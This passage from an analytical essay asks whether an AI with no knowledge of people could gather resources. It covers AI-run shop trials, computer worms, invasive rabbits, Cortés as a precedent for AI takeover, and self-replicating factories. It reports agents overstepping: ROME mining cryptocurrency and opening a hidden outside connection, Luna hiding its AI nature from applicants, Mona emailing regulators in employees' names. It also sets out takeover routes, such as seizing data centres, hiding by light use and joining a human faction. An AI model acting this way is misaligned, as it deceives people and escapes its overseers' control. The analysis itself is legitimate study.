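| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.50 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.66 | 42% |

A program that simply followed sales multiplied its starting money by more than five. All five language models chose a less profitable range of products than the program did, although they had been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like to eat and drink. GPT-6.1 Sol still beat the program, probably in part because it kept its machines fuller, which makes the simulated customers buy more. It doesn't seem to have won by understanding the customers better, since its prices were further from the best available than any other agent's.

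Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing an agent ignorant of people. But the program's designers knew it would need to forecast demand, try out prices and restock regularly, and they wrote those procedures for it. A physics-only system would have to discover them. The simulation also guarantees that suppliers deliver and that the machines are allowed to be where they are.

#### Suppliers with a hidden lowest price

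E-Commerce Bench also includes negotiation but makes cheating much harder. An agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year, choosing among 6,886 products and 576 suppliers. A formula again determines what customers buy. A second program sets each supplier's prices and determines whether the supplier accepts an offer. A language model only puts those decisions into words, so an agent can't persuade a supplier to sell below its hidden minimum price, whatever it says.

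One supplier, for example, opens at 149.81 yuan for a product that normally sells for 199.75, and its hidden minimum price is 101.27. An agent that accepts the opening price gets about half of the 98.48 yuan between the minimum and the normal selling price. To get more, it has to raise its offers slowly, because suppliers concede less to an agent that gives way fast, which it could learn from the numbers alone.

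Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some charge for worthless memberships or promise discounts they never give, and others deliver only 60 to 70 percent of what the agent paid for. An agent could detect the short deliveries by counting boxes. The other schemes are harder to detect because these suppliers' prices are within the range that honest suppliers charge, and the best evidence is in what they write.

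Fan and colleagues tested 18 models. GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, finishing with an average of 1.43 million yuan, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profits were only middling. So an agent could do very well in this market despite being easy to deceive, provided it was good at the rest of the business. Sixteen of the models showed no clear sign of getting better prices when they returned to a supplier, which suggests that they made little use of experience from earlier negotiations.

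An agent with only interface knowledge might survive in this simulation. It has to buy through a chat window, but a program reads its offers from a fixed format in each message, so it could in principle trade by sending numbers. The membership scheme would not affect it, because the simulation charges the fee only when the agent agrees in words. It would still overpay some fraudulent suppliers, but could limit the losses by comparing quotes.

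### A refrigerator in an office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a language model in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and secretly posed as its wholesaler. The first version, in early 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money.

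A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where employees could get it free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It bought metal cubes because customers thought they were funny, then sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense if 99 percent of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

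Claudius also got confused about what it was. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model trained without human writing would be unlikely to mistake itself for a person, because it would have no human role to adopt.

#### What made the shop profitable

In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, such as a web browser and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. This made prices higher and promised waits longer, but more realistic. These improvements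 gave Claudius more information about its own costs, and none required a better understanding of people. But Anthropic changed several things at once, so it can't say exactly how much each contributed.

Adding a second agent as a boss helped less. This agent, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model, so they had much the same weaknesses.

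Claudius was still easy to lead astray. An engineer suggested a contract that fixed the price of onions for January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price in January. If the market price rose to 80 cents, the shop would pay the engineer $60. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts. Congress had passed it after two traders cornered the onion market. Someone who knew only economics could work out why people might want such a contract, but not that it is illegal for onions and legal for wheat.

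On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius offered to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by someone called Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim and soon announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to restore Cash to the job.

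These customers worked at an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did the same when they got a machine of their own. Futurism reports that the agent running it, which started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and that the journalists talked it into giving away its stock. Customers can't manipulate a conventional vending machine this way because they can't talk to it. Ordinary shoppers might be less persistent, but a business with a lot of money would attract people with stronger reasons to manipulate its agent.

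### Shops with leases and employees

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. It signed a three-year, $7,500-a-month lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to work full time.

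Hiring involved the highest level on the scale of knowledge, because Luna predicted how applicants would react to learning that it was an AI and chose to withhold that fact from some of them. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did so when it judged that knowing would make them less likely to take the job.

Luna was less good at managing the staff it hired. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes early problems with work schedules and large, unnecessary orders. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then forgotten it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Andon Labs staff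 reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop had not made a profit by then, and a journalist who visited in September found no customers.

#### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also found premises for a café in Stockholm and, in April 2026, put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of the business. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. These are small versions of steps that took years in Abilene, and Mona completed them quickly enough for the café to open.

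The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) later reported sales of just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early balance doesn't show that the business was bound to fail. But by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Many early customers had come because an AI was in charge, as one told Euronews (2026). That novelty would not draw customers if AI-run cafés were common.

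Mona, an AI agent running a cafe in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days forgot to order bread. A member of Andon Labs' staff told reporters that Mona probably forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

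Mona also sent e-mails to city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Whatever its reason, this made the e-mails appear to come from people the city could hold responsible. An agent that knew only how to format a permit application would have had no reason to use an employee's name instead of its own.

#### What people did for the agents

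Neither agent had to get its own lease, which would have been the hardest thing for it to obtain. Andon Labs signed the leases, so the shops don't test whether an agent could persuade a landlord or pass identity checks by itself. The company also formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's judgement. Co-founder Lukas Petersson's description of the businesses as having no human decision-makers, reported in Fortune (2026), applies only to routine decisions. Luna writes in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* that it asks a human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

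### Sorting the failures

The errors in these trials have at least four causes, and ignorance of people accounts for fewer of them than one might expect.

| Cause | Examples | Would a system ignorant of people do worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of people, or credulity | Charging $3 for a drink that is free nearby; believing a false claim about a vote | Probably, if it could understand messages at all |
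| Ignorance of the physical world | Eggs in a high-speed oven; canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Not if it had been trained in physics and chemistry |
| Poor memory | A forgotten attendance policy; thousands of gloves | No, and keeping a simple record would help any system |
| Over-helpfulness | Discounts for almost everyone; selling metal cubes at a loss | No, because this comes from training to please users |

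Some cases fit more than one row. Claudius may have accepted the false vote because it didn't expect people to lie, or because it had learned to agree with them. The models had almost certainly read about the laws relevant to the onion contract and the $10 wage in training and failed to recall them when needed, although both mistakes look like ignorance of the law. Cash cancelled the onion contract as soon as someone mentioned the law, whereas a system that had never encountered laws would have needed a much longer explanation.

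Errors in memory and planning also caused many of the failures in AutoVend, where the models had no people to misunderstand. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had made 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute stock it didn't have, corrected the mistake and repeated it five days later. The stock-control program avoids such errors because it calculates every order from current records.

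Knowledge of people matters more than the anecdotes suggest. Journalists and companies pick the funniest errors and rarely describe the hundreds of messages that went well, which is where the agents used that knowledge most. Mona could ask a wholesaler for an account because it had learned from human text what wholesalers are, what they need to know about a customer and how to write a polite e-mail. Without such knowledge, the stock-control program could not have opened the café.

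The trials are therefore a misleading guide to how a system that knows only physics would perform. Such a system would lack some of the language models' weaknesses, particularly their tendency to try to please people, but also the abilities that let them start a business. A direct test would train an agent only on simulations and measurements, then have it buy from real sellers. It could begin with sellers that publish prices and accept orders in a fixed format, and gradually move to ones that expect a conversation.

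### Whether an agent can pay for itself

To keep running without anyone's support, an agent would need enough revenue over the long run to cover its computing costs as well as its spending on goods, rent and wages. If it earned less, it would need a sponsor or savings. It could use any surplus to grow.

The Stockholm café fails the test badly. Tuutti reports that on many days running Mona costs at least as much as the café takes in, so on those days the business would make no profit even if the coffee, the premises and the baristas were free. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol increased its assets by 269,000 yuan, somewhat under $40,000, and the model fees were about $240. The main difference is that AutoVend's formula sends customers to the machines at roughly the rate at which people use established ones, whereas a new café has to attract them.

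An agent could also sell its work online and avoid paying rent. For work paid by the job, it covers its costs if *s* × *p* is at least *c*, where *s* is the chance that the client accepts the work, *p* is the payment and *c* is the average cost of an attempt. The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, gives a rough estimate of *s*. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. The projects were worth about $600 on average, so if the accepted ones were typical in value, that agent would have earned about $15 per attempt. If each attempt cost $30, an agent would need to succeed 5 percent of the time to break even. The agents tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones should do better.

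The formula leaves out reputation. A freelancer who fails 19 jobs out of 20 soon stops getting offers, however little each attempt cost. An agent would have to choose jobs it could finish, and clients would have to be willing to hire it again. It could learn which jobs to accept from its own record of payments and refusals, without knowing what disappointed clients think.

An agent that covered its costs would still be far from large-scale acquisition. Opus 5 multiplied its $500 by about 22 in a simulated year. At that rate, it would have more than the Abilene data centre cost by the end of the sixth year, but a vending machine has too few customers to sustain such growth. E-Commerce Bench builds in a similar limit. For one accessory on a busy Saturday, its formula cut expected sales from 128 units to 9 because the agent already offered so many similar goods. To keep growing, an agent would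 have to enter new markets and sign new leases, which Andon Labs did for its agents.

Every agent in these trials also bought too little to affect prices or alarm a regulator. Seven of Andon Labs' real vending machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods by August 2025, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The trials don't show how suppliers and governments would respond to an AI system that tried to acquire a tenth of the world's chips. They also don't show what an agent would do if it couldn't earn enough but had a chance to take computing power. Alibaba's ROME model took computing power during its training, when it diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency.

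## Cases of taking without trade: organisms, computer worms and conquest

ROME took computing power instead of buying it. Organisms, computer worms and armies have also taken resources without trade, often on a far larger scale. Some did so without any knowledge of people, while others depended on understanding the people they took from. These cases give some idea of how much a taker can acquire before its ignorance of people starts to matter, though none of them shows what an AI system would do.

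### Organisms

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide, releasing oxygen as waste. Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015), in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, think cyanobacteria may have originated more than 3 billion years ago. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. West (2022), in *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, calls this "a death sentence" for the many organisms to which oxygen was toxic. Photosynthesis now stores energy at roughly 100 terawatts, about five times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Only cyanobacteria, and the plants and algae that inherited the machinery from them, release oxygen this way.

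Cyanobacteria did all this without representing anything, and nobody was there to resist them. Their growth still had limits. *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth* (Mrnjavac, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2024) describes 2 billion years in which oxygen stayed at about 1 percent of its present level. One proposed reason is that the enzyme microbes use to extract nitrogen from the air stops working when exposed to oxygen, so cyanobacteria that released more oxygen would have starved themselves of nitrogen. Other organisms also adapted. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event and terminated the Lomagundi excursion* (Trost, Gennis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the enzymes that consume oxygen in respiration arose after oxygen levels began to rise.

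#### Rabbits in Australia

Unlike cyanobacteria, which took things that no person owned, European rabbits in Australia took pasture from farmers. Settlers had kept domestic rabbits since 1788, but these spread only locally. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the invasion of the whole continent began with the release of a small group of wild rabbits in 1859. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that the rabbits multiplied by the millions within a decade because the mild winters let them breed all year. If two dozen rabbits became ten million in ten years, their number doubled every six or seven months. The rabbits ruined crops, competed with livestock and stripped the soil of plants, causing serious erosion. Common estimates put their present cost to Australian farming at about 200 million Australian dollars a year.

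*Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* reports that wild rabbits, first released in the late 1850s, occupied all the suitable open country of New Zealand's South Island by 1900. That area was about 150,000 square kilometres, so they spread over roughly 3,500 square kilometres a year. They took until 1948 to reach most of the suitable habitat in the North Island, because farmers there had to turn forest into pasture first. The rabbits didn't need to know anything about farmers, even though their spread depended heavily on what farmers did.

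People tried to stop the rabbits. Western Australia finished a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long in 1907, but some rabbits had already got past it. Scientists then tried a South American virus that causes myxomatosis. The first field releases failed because the scientists had chosen dry country without the mosquitoes that carry the virus. From December 1950 the virus spread across south-eastern Australia and cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 percent. Two years later, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, milder strains of the virus had appeared and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

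The rabbits didn't know they were under attack, and their attackers had studied them closely. The rabbits survived because there were hundreds of millions of them and the remaining tenth could breed. An AI system that lost 90 percent of its servers to a response it hadn't foreseen would recover only if it could replace them faster than people removed the rest.

#### How far the comparison carries over

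Cyanobacteria may have existed for 600 million years before they changed the atmosphere, but evolution is slow because it finds designs by blind trial and error. A system expert in physics could design a solar collector much faster. A more important difference between organisms and AI systems is that organisms copy themselves. A stolen chip can't make another chip the way a rabbit makes more rabbits out of grass, so an AI system without machines that can reproduce themselves has to get every additional chip from the people who make or own them.

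The famous cases are also unusual. Most species that people carry to a new country never become established, and domestic rabbits lived in Australia for 70 years without overrunning it. The later spread of wild rabbits is evidence that an organism can take resources across a continent while knowing nothing about human society, but it is little help in estimating how often that would happen.

### Computer worms and stolen computing power

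A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began spreading early on January 25, 2003, and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 75,000 infected computers.

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. Each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply. If 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, about one copy in 57,000 would reach one. Infected computers sent an average of 4,000 copies a second in the early stages. At that rate, each would infect another about every 14 seconds, and the total would double about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an observed doubling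 time of 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected computer could become 75,000 in just over two minutes, but growth slowed when the copies clogged the networks.

The worm contained only interface knowledge, namely the form of a message that one Microsoft database program would accept and mishandle. It contained nothing about who owned the computers, but it did depend on many owners not having installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier. The worm's author may have counted on this neglect, but the program worked without any information about it.

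Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy because hardly any important service used the same channel. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer's traffic revealed its presence, and they add that if it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify it.

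#### A network of cameras

Later attackers assembled larger collections of machines, called botnets, that they could control remotely. The Mirai botnet of 2016 had about 600,000 machines at its peak, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. Early on it doubled in size roughly every 75 minutes. It broke into machines by trying some 60 combinations of factory user names and passwords, which worked because many people never change the password on a camera. Mirai's programmers knew this about human behaviour and built the list of combinations into the program, so the program itself needed no model of people.

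In October 2016 attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for several hours. Owners could remove Mirai from a camera by restarting it, but the camera often caught it again within minutes if they kept the old password. Three young men pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to creating Mirai. By then one of them had published the code, and other people were running their own versions.

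#### How much computing power this was

Slammer and Mirai took over many machines but very little computing power by present standards. A typical server in 2003 could do perhaps 5 billion calculations a second, so the 75,000 that Slammer infected could do about 375 trillion. A single Nvidia H100 chip does nearly 1,000 trillion of the low-precision calculations that AI systems use. The chip is about 15 times slower at a higher precision, but even then about six of them would match all the machines Slammer infected. Mirai's cameras and routers probably had no more computing power in total. The data centre in Abilene has the equivalent of about a million H100s.

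A worm would get more computing power from modern machines. Ten million home computers that each did a trillion calculations a second would match 10,000 H100s, which is only 1 percent of Abilene. Their internet connections would also be far too slow for most of the work a large AI model involves. To take computing power on a large scale, a system would have to take over data centres, whose owners monitor them much more closely than a camera's owner monitors a camera.

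#### Turning stolen computing into money

Criminals who take over computers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, doing long calculations for a digital currency's network in return for new coins. By early 2018, the Smominru botnet had infected more than half a million Windows computers and mined coins worth about $3 million, around a ten-thousandth of the cost of Abilene. The coins go straight to a cryptographic wallet, so a program could collect them with interface knowledge alone.

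Mining is also a wasteful way to steal. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that attackers who mined on victims' rented cloud servers cost the victims $53 for every dollar the attackers made. If that ratio held at any scale, an attacker would have to run up about $1.7 trillion in other people's bills to make the $31.2 billion that Abilene cost, and somebody would notice well before then.

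Defenders no longer wait for the bill to find out that someone is mining cryptocurrency on their computers. Datadog's *Crypto miner process observed*, documentation from a company that monitors computer systems, describes a rule that raises an alert when a mining program starts. It explains that mining takes over the processor and slows legitimate services. In May 2026 Datadog began replacing this rule with one that combines several signs of mining to reduce false alarms. A miner can use less of the processor to avoid attention, but then it also mines less.

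### What happened with ROME

The best-known case of an AI agent taking computing power comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team linked to Alibaba. The paper is mostly about training ROME, a language model that writes code and uses software tools. A short passage on safety describes an incident that began when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some consisted of attempts to reach other parts of the internal network.

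The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals during several training runs, and the team's logs showed that they coincided with episodes in which a model was running code. The team concluded that the model had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and, in the most striking instance, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of the model's tasks or needed to complete them. In response, the team trained the model on examples of safe behaviour in similar situations. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

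The paper doesn't say how many processors the model diverted, for how long, or whether it earned any coins, so nobody can compare the incident with Smominru. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper describes the incident in a chapter about producing training data, for which the team had several models work through tasks, but attributes the behaviour to ROME's later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions.

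It is also unclear why the model mined cryptocurrency. The paper calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" without explaining what goal it served. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects it to convergent instrumental goals, while Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* treats it as a by-product of training and says the trigger is unclear. The case for instrumental convergence looks weak, because an agent that needed more computing power for its task would have kept the processors working on that task. Mining exchanges computing power for money, which helps only an agent that plans to spend it, and the paper mentions no attempt to do so.

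After the story reached the news in March 2026, a social media statement presented as coming from the team gave a milder account. According to the statement, a model was investigating unusual processor use in a security exercise and simulated a miner so that it would have a suspicious program to examine. The statement added that monitoring caught this immediately in an isolated environment and that nothing outside was affected. The paper describes mining that was unrelated to the task, crossed the intended boundary and happened repeatedly, which is hard to reconcile with the statement. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had escaped to the wider internet on their own.

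Whatever the model was doing, it was using knowledge from human text. Mining calculations are useful only because people will give something for the coins, so a system that knew only physics would have no reason to do them. It might still take the processors and use them to run its own search for materials. That would require less knowledge than mining and might be harder to spot, because a firewall that monitors network traffic has little to flag when a program only calculates.

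### Cortés in Mexico

Bacteria, rabbits and computer worms took what they could reach but could not get help from those they took it from. Hernán Cortés, however, recruited most of his army from the peoples he was conquering. He landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell in August 1521, and Spain claimed authority over several million people.

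Cortés had found interpreters before he met the Aztecs. Gerónimo de Aguilar was a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned a Mayan language. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom Maya leaders gave to the Spaniards, spoke that language and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. At first Cortés spoke through both in turn, and later through Malintzin alone. He learned that many cities resented the tribute they paid to Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, fought the Spaniards for a few weeks and then joined them.

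These alliances saved him when the Aztecs fought back. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them, and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox then killed a large part of the capital's population. In the final assault, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. In 1517, two years before Cortés arrived, the Spaniard Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Maya territory with about 110 men and no allies, and lost around half of them in a single battle. His force was much smaller than the one Cortés brought, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that Cortés needed his allies.

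#### A precedent for takeover?

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to argue against a model of conquest he considers simplistic, in which a group can take over only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés began with a tiny fraction of the Aztecs' strength and knew very little about Mexico. His steel, horses and guns helped, but they weren't overwhelming. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards also compensated for much of their weakness with strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had because they had done this kind of thing before. He concludes that an AI system might take over with moderately better technology and cunning, even if it started with few resources. When critics replied that disease was the main reason the Spaniards won, he pointed to the Portuguese, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean in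 the same period without that advantage.

The historian Matthew Restall disputes much of the story on which such comparisons rest. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that Cortés was unexceptional and mostly followed routines from earlier Spanish expeditions, such as finding interpreters and seizing a local ruler. The story that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire comes largely from the Spaniards themselves, who wrote to the king hoping for rewards and had reason to leave out their allies. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans and others pursued their own aims in the war and that Cortés was often not in control. The conquest also continued long after the capital fell, as the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

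The point about routines fits Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience quite well, but the point about allies is more damaging. If the Spaniards were about 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan, the conquest is better evidence that a newcomer with useful weapons can join an existing conflict and end up dominant than that a small force can overcome a large one. An AI system might do something similar by making itself valuable to one side in a human dispute, but it would have to understand its allies' plans for it well enough to avoid being used.

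Both accounts make Cortés a bad model for a system ignorant of people. He knew little about the Aztecs, but he had lived in Spain's Caribbean colonies for about 15 years and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. He knew what bribes, threats and alliances were, and could assume that the Aztecs' neighbours did too. He needed only a few months and two interpreters to learn the local details. A system that had never encountered the idea of an alliance would have much more to learn, and would have to learn it while people fought back.

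### When people notice and resist

These cases suggest that a taker needs no knowledge of people until they notice and resist, and may not need it even then if it grows much faster than they can respond. People noticed Slammer quickly but still failed to stop its spread. If a taker's holdings double every *d* days and people need *r* days to respond effectively, the holdings multiply by up to 2^(*r*/*d*) in the meantime. Slammer could have doubled more than 400 times in the hour before network operators began blocking it, but it ran out of computers to infect long before then. The rabbits had about 90 years before the virus arrived, and they ran out of land.

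Physical resources are usually much slower to take. A single large data centre takes two and a half years to build, so it would be remarkable if a system seized power stations and data centres fast enough to double its holdings every year. Even at that rate, its holdings would have grown by only 6 percent if people responded within a month.

A system could avoid this limit by taking control of existing data centres through software, perhaps in minutes. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. AsiaOne mentions agents developed by OpenAI that escaped a laboratory in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But a data centre needs electricity and cooling from outside, and its owner can cut the power. A system that captured one without understanding people might hold it for a few hours, and could not predict who would come to switch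 it off or persuade them not to.

It could try to stay hidden instead. A program can learn from experience that it tends to lose machines it uses heavily, and so use them more lightly, without knowing that angry owners are the cause. But large-scale taking is, by definition, big enough to matter to a national or world supply. Other users will notice that they have less of the resource and try to find out why, unless nobody was using it before, as with sunlight when cyanobacteria began to collect it.

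## Engineering studies of industry without people

A system that could make machines out of rock and sunlight would have much less reason to buy or steal them. It would need factories that build more factories. Engineers have studied such factories for decades and found nothing in physics that rules them out. But every design starts with machines people made, and most still need parts from people for years.

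### Machines that copy themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) describe his simplest version in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and has an arm and a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, and then throws it back or joins it to the parts already assembled. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies the tape into it and switches it on.

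An old objection to self-replicating machines is that each would have to contain a description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem because its tape describes only the machinery, and the machine can copy the tape without a description of it.

A machine that assembles copies of itself from supplied parts does not understand what it is building or anything about people. But someone has to supply the parts, and self-replication becomes trivial if they are complicated enough. A robot that only has to insert a fuse into another finished robot has reproduced in a sense, but a factory elsewhere did nearly all the work.

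The closure of a self-reproducing industrial system is the share of its parts, by mass or by type, that it can make itself. High closure is difficult because each machine added to make a missing part has parts that must also be made. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), this chain ends only if the machinery for making each type of part adds, on average, fewer than one new type. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 types of part and each adds 0.8 new types on average. The first 1,000 types lead to 800 more, those lead to 640, and the total approaches 1,000/(1 − 0.8), or 5,000. The world economy makes all its own machines, so some finite list of parts must be enough, but Freitas and Zachary did not know how short it could be.

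### A factory that grows on the Moon

In the summer of 1980 a NASA team designed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would level the ground and melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor 120 metres across. Others would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the edge. One section of the factory would extract metals and chemicals from the soil, another would make parts from them, and a third would assemble the parts into machines, including machines to expand the factory. A roof of solar cells would supply about 2 megawatts.

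Freitas and Zachary, who based their paper on this study, assume that the seed takes a year to set up and can then make its own mass in a year. If each seed builds its own copy, there are 512 by the tenth year. If all the machines cooperate on one copy at a time, each new copy starts work sooner, and *N* seeds exist after 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* years. Annual output then reaches about a million tonnes after ten years and about 4 billion tonnes after 18, roughly what all human industry produced at the time. But the one-year copying time was a trial value, which they did not derive from the speed of any real machine.

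They also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. A factory made from 18 well-chosen elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to get enough of every element. A factory that used all 84 elements of American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms. Either could get more than 90 percent of its materials from 14 kilograms of soil or less. A system could therefore avoid much of the trade for rare metals by designing its machines around common ones, which is a problem in chemistry and engineering.

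Closure is harder to achieve for parts than for raw materials. Earlier studies of space factories, which did not have to reproduce themselves, estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable. Engineers planned to send the remaining parts from Earth. They called these "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

### The last four percent

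Building a million tonnes of plant at 96 percent closure by mass still takes 40,000 tonnes of parts from outside. If the plant then doubles every year, the first doubling takes another 40,000 tonnes, the second 80,000 and the third 160,000. On Earth, the difficulty is getting somebody to make the parts and agree to sell them, more than moving them, since one large cargo ship could carry 40,000 tonnes.

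Closure by mass also overstates a system's independence. Each Nvidia H100 chip contains about 1.5 grams of silicon, so a million of them contain about 1.5 tonnes. A million-tonne plant could have 99.999 percent closure by mass and still have to get every processor from one of the few companies that make them.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes reaching full closure gradually. The first machines on the Moon would be modern ones from Earth, too few to copy themselves. These machines would build a cruder and heavier second generation, something like the machines of the 1700s, and each later generation would be more advanced.

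| Generation | What it adds | Electronics made on the Moon | Who controls the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | None | People, mostly from Earth |
| 2 | Plastics, rubber | A few simple components | People on Earth |
| 3 | Circuit boards, more chemicals | 90% | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | Lithography machines for making chips | 95% | Robots under close supervision |
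| 5 | Chips and robots | 99% | Robots under loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything else | 100% | Robots, almost alone |

The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes and makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour, or about 24.5 tonnes a year if it has sunlight 70 percent of the time. The second generation is about 2.5 times as heavy because it is made from crude materials, so that output is enough for roughly 1.3 new sets a year. In the model, 41 tonnes from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry with 100,000 robots if the machines work at full speed. At half speed, 12 tonnes grow into 156 tonnes with 60 robots.

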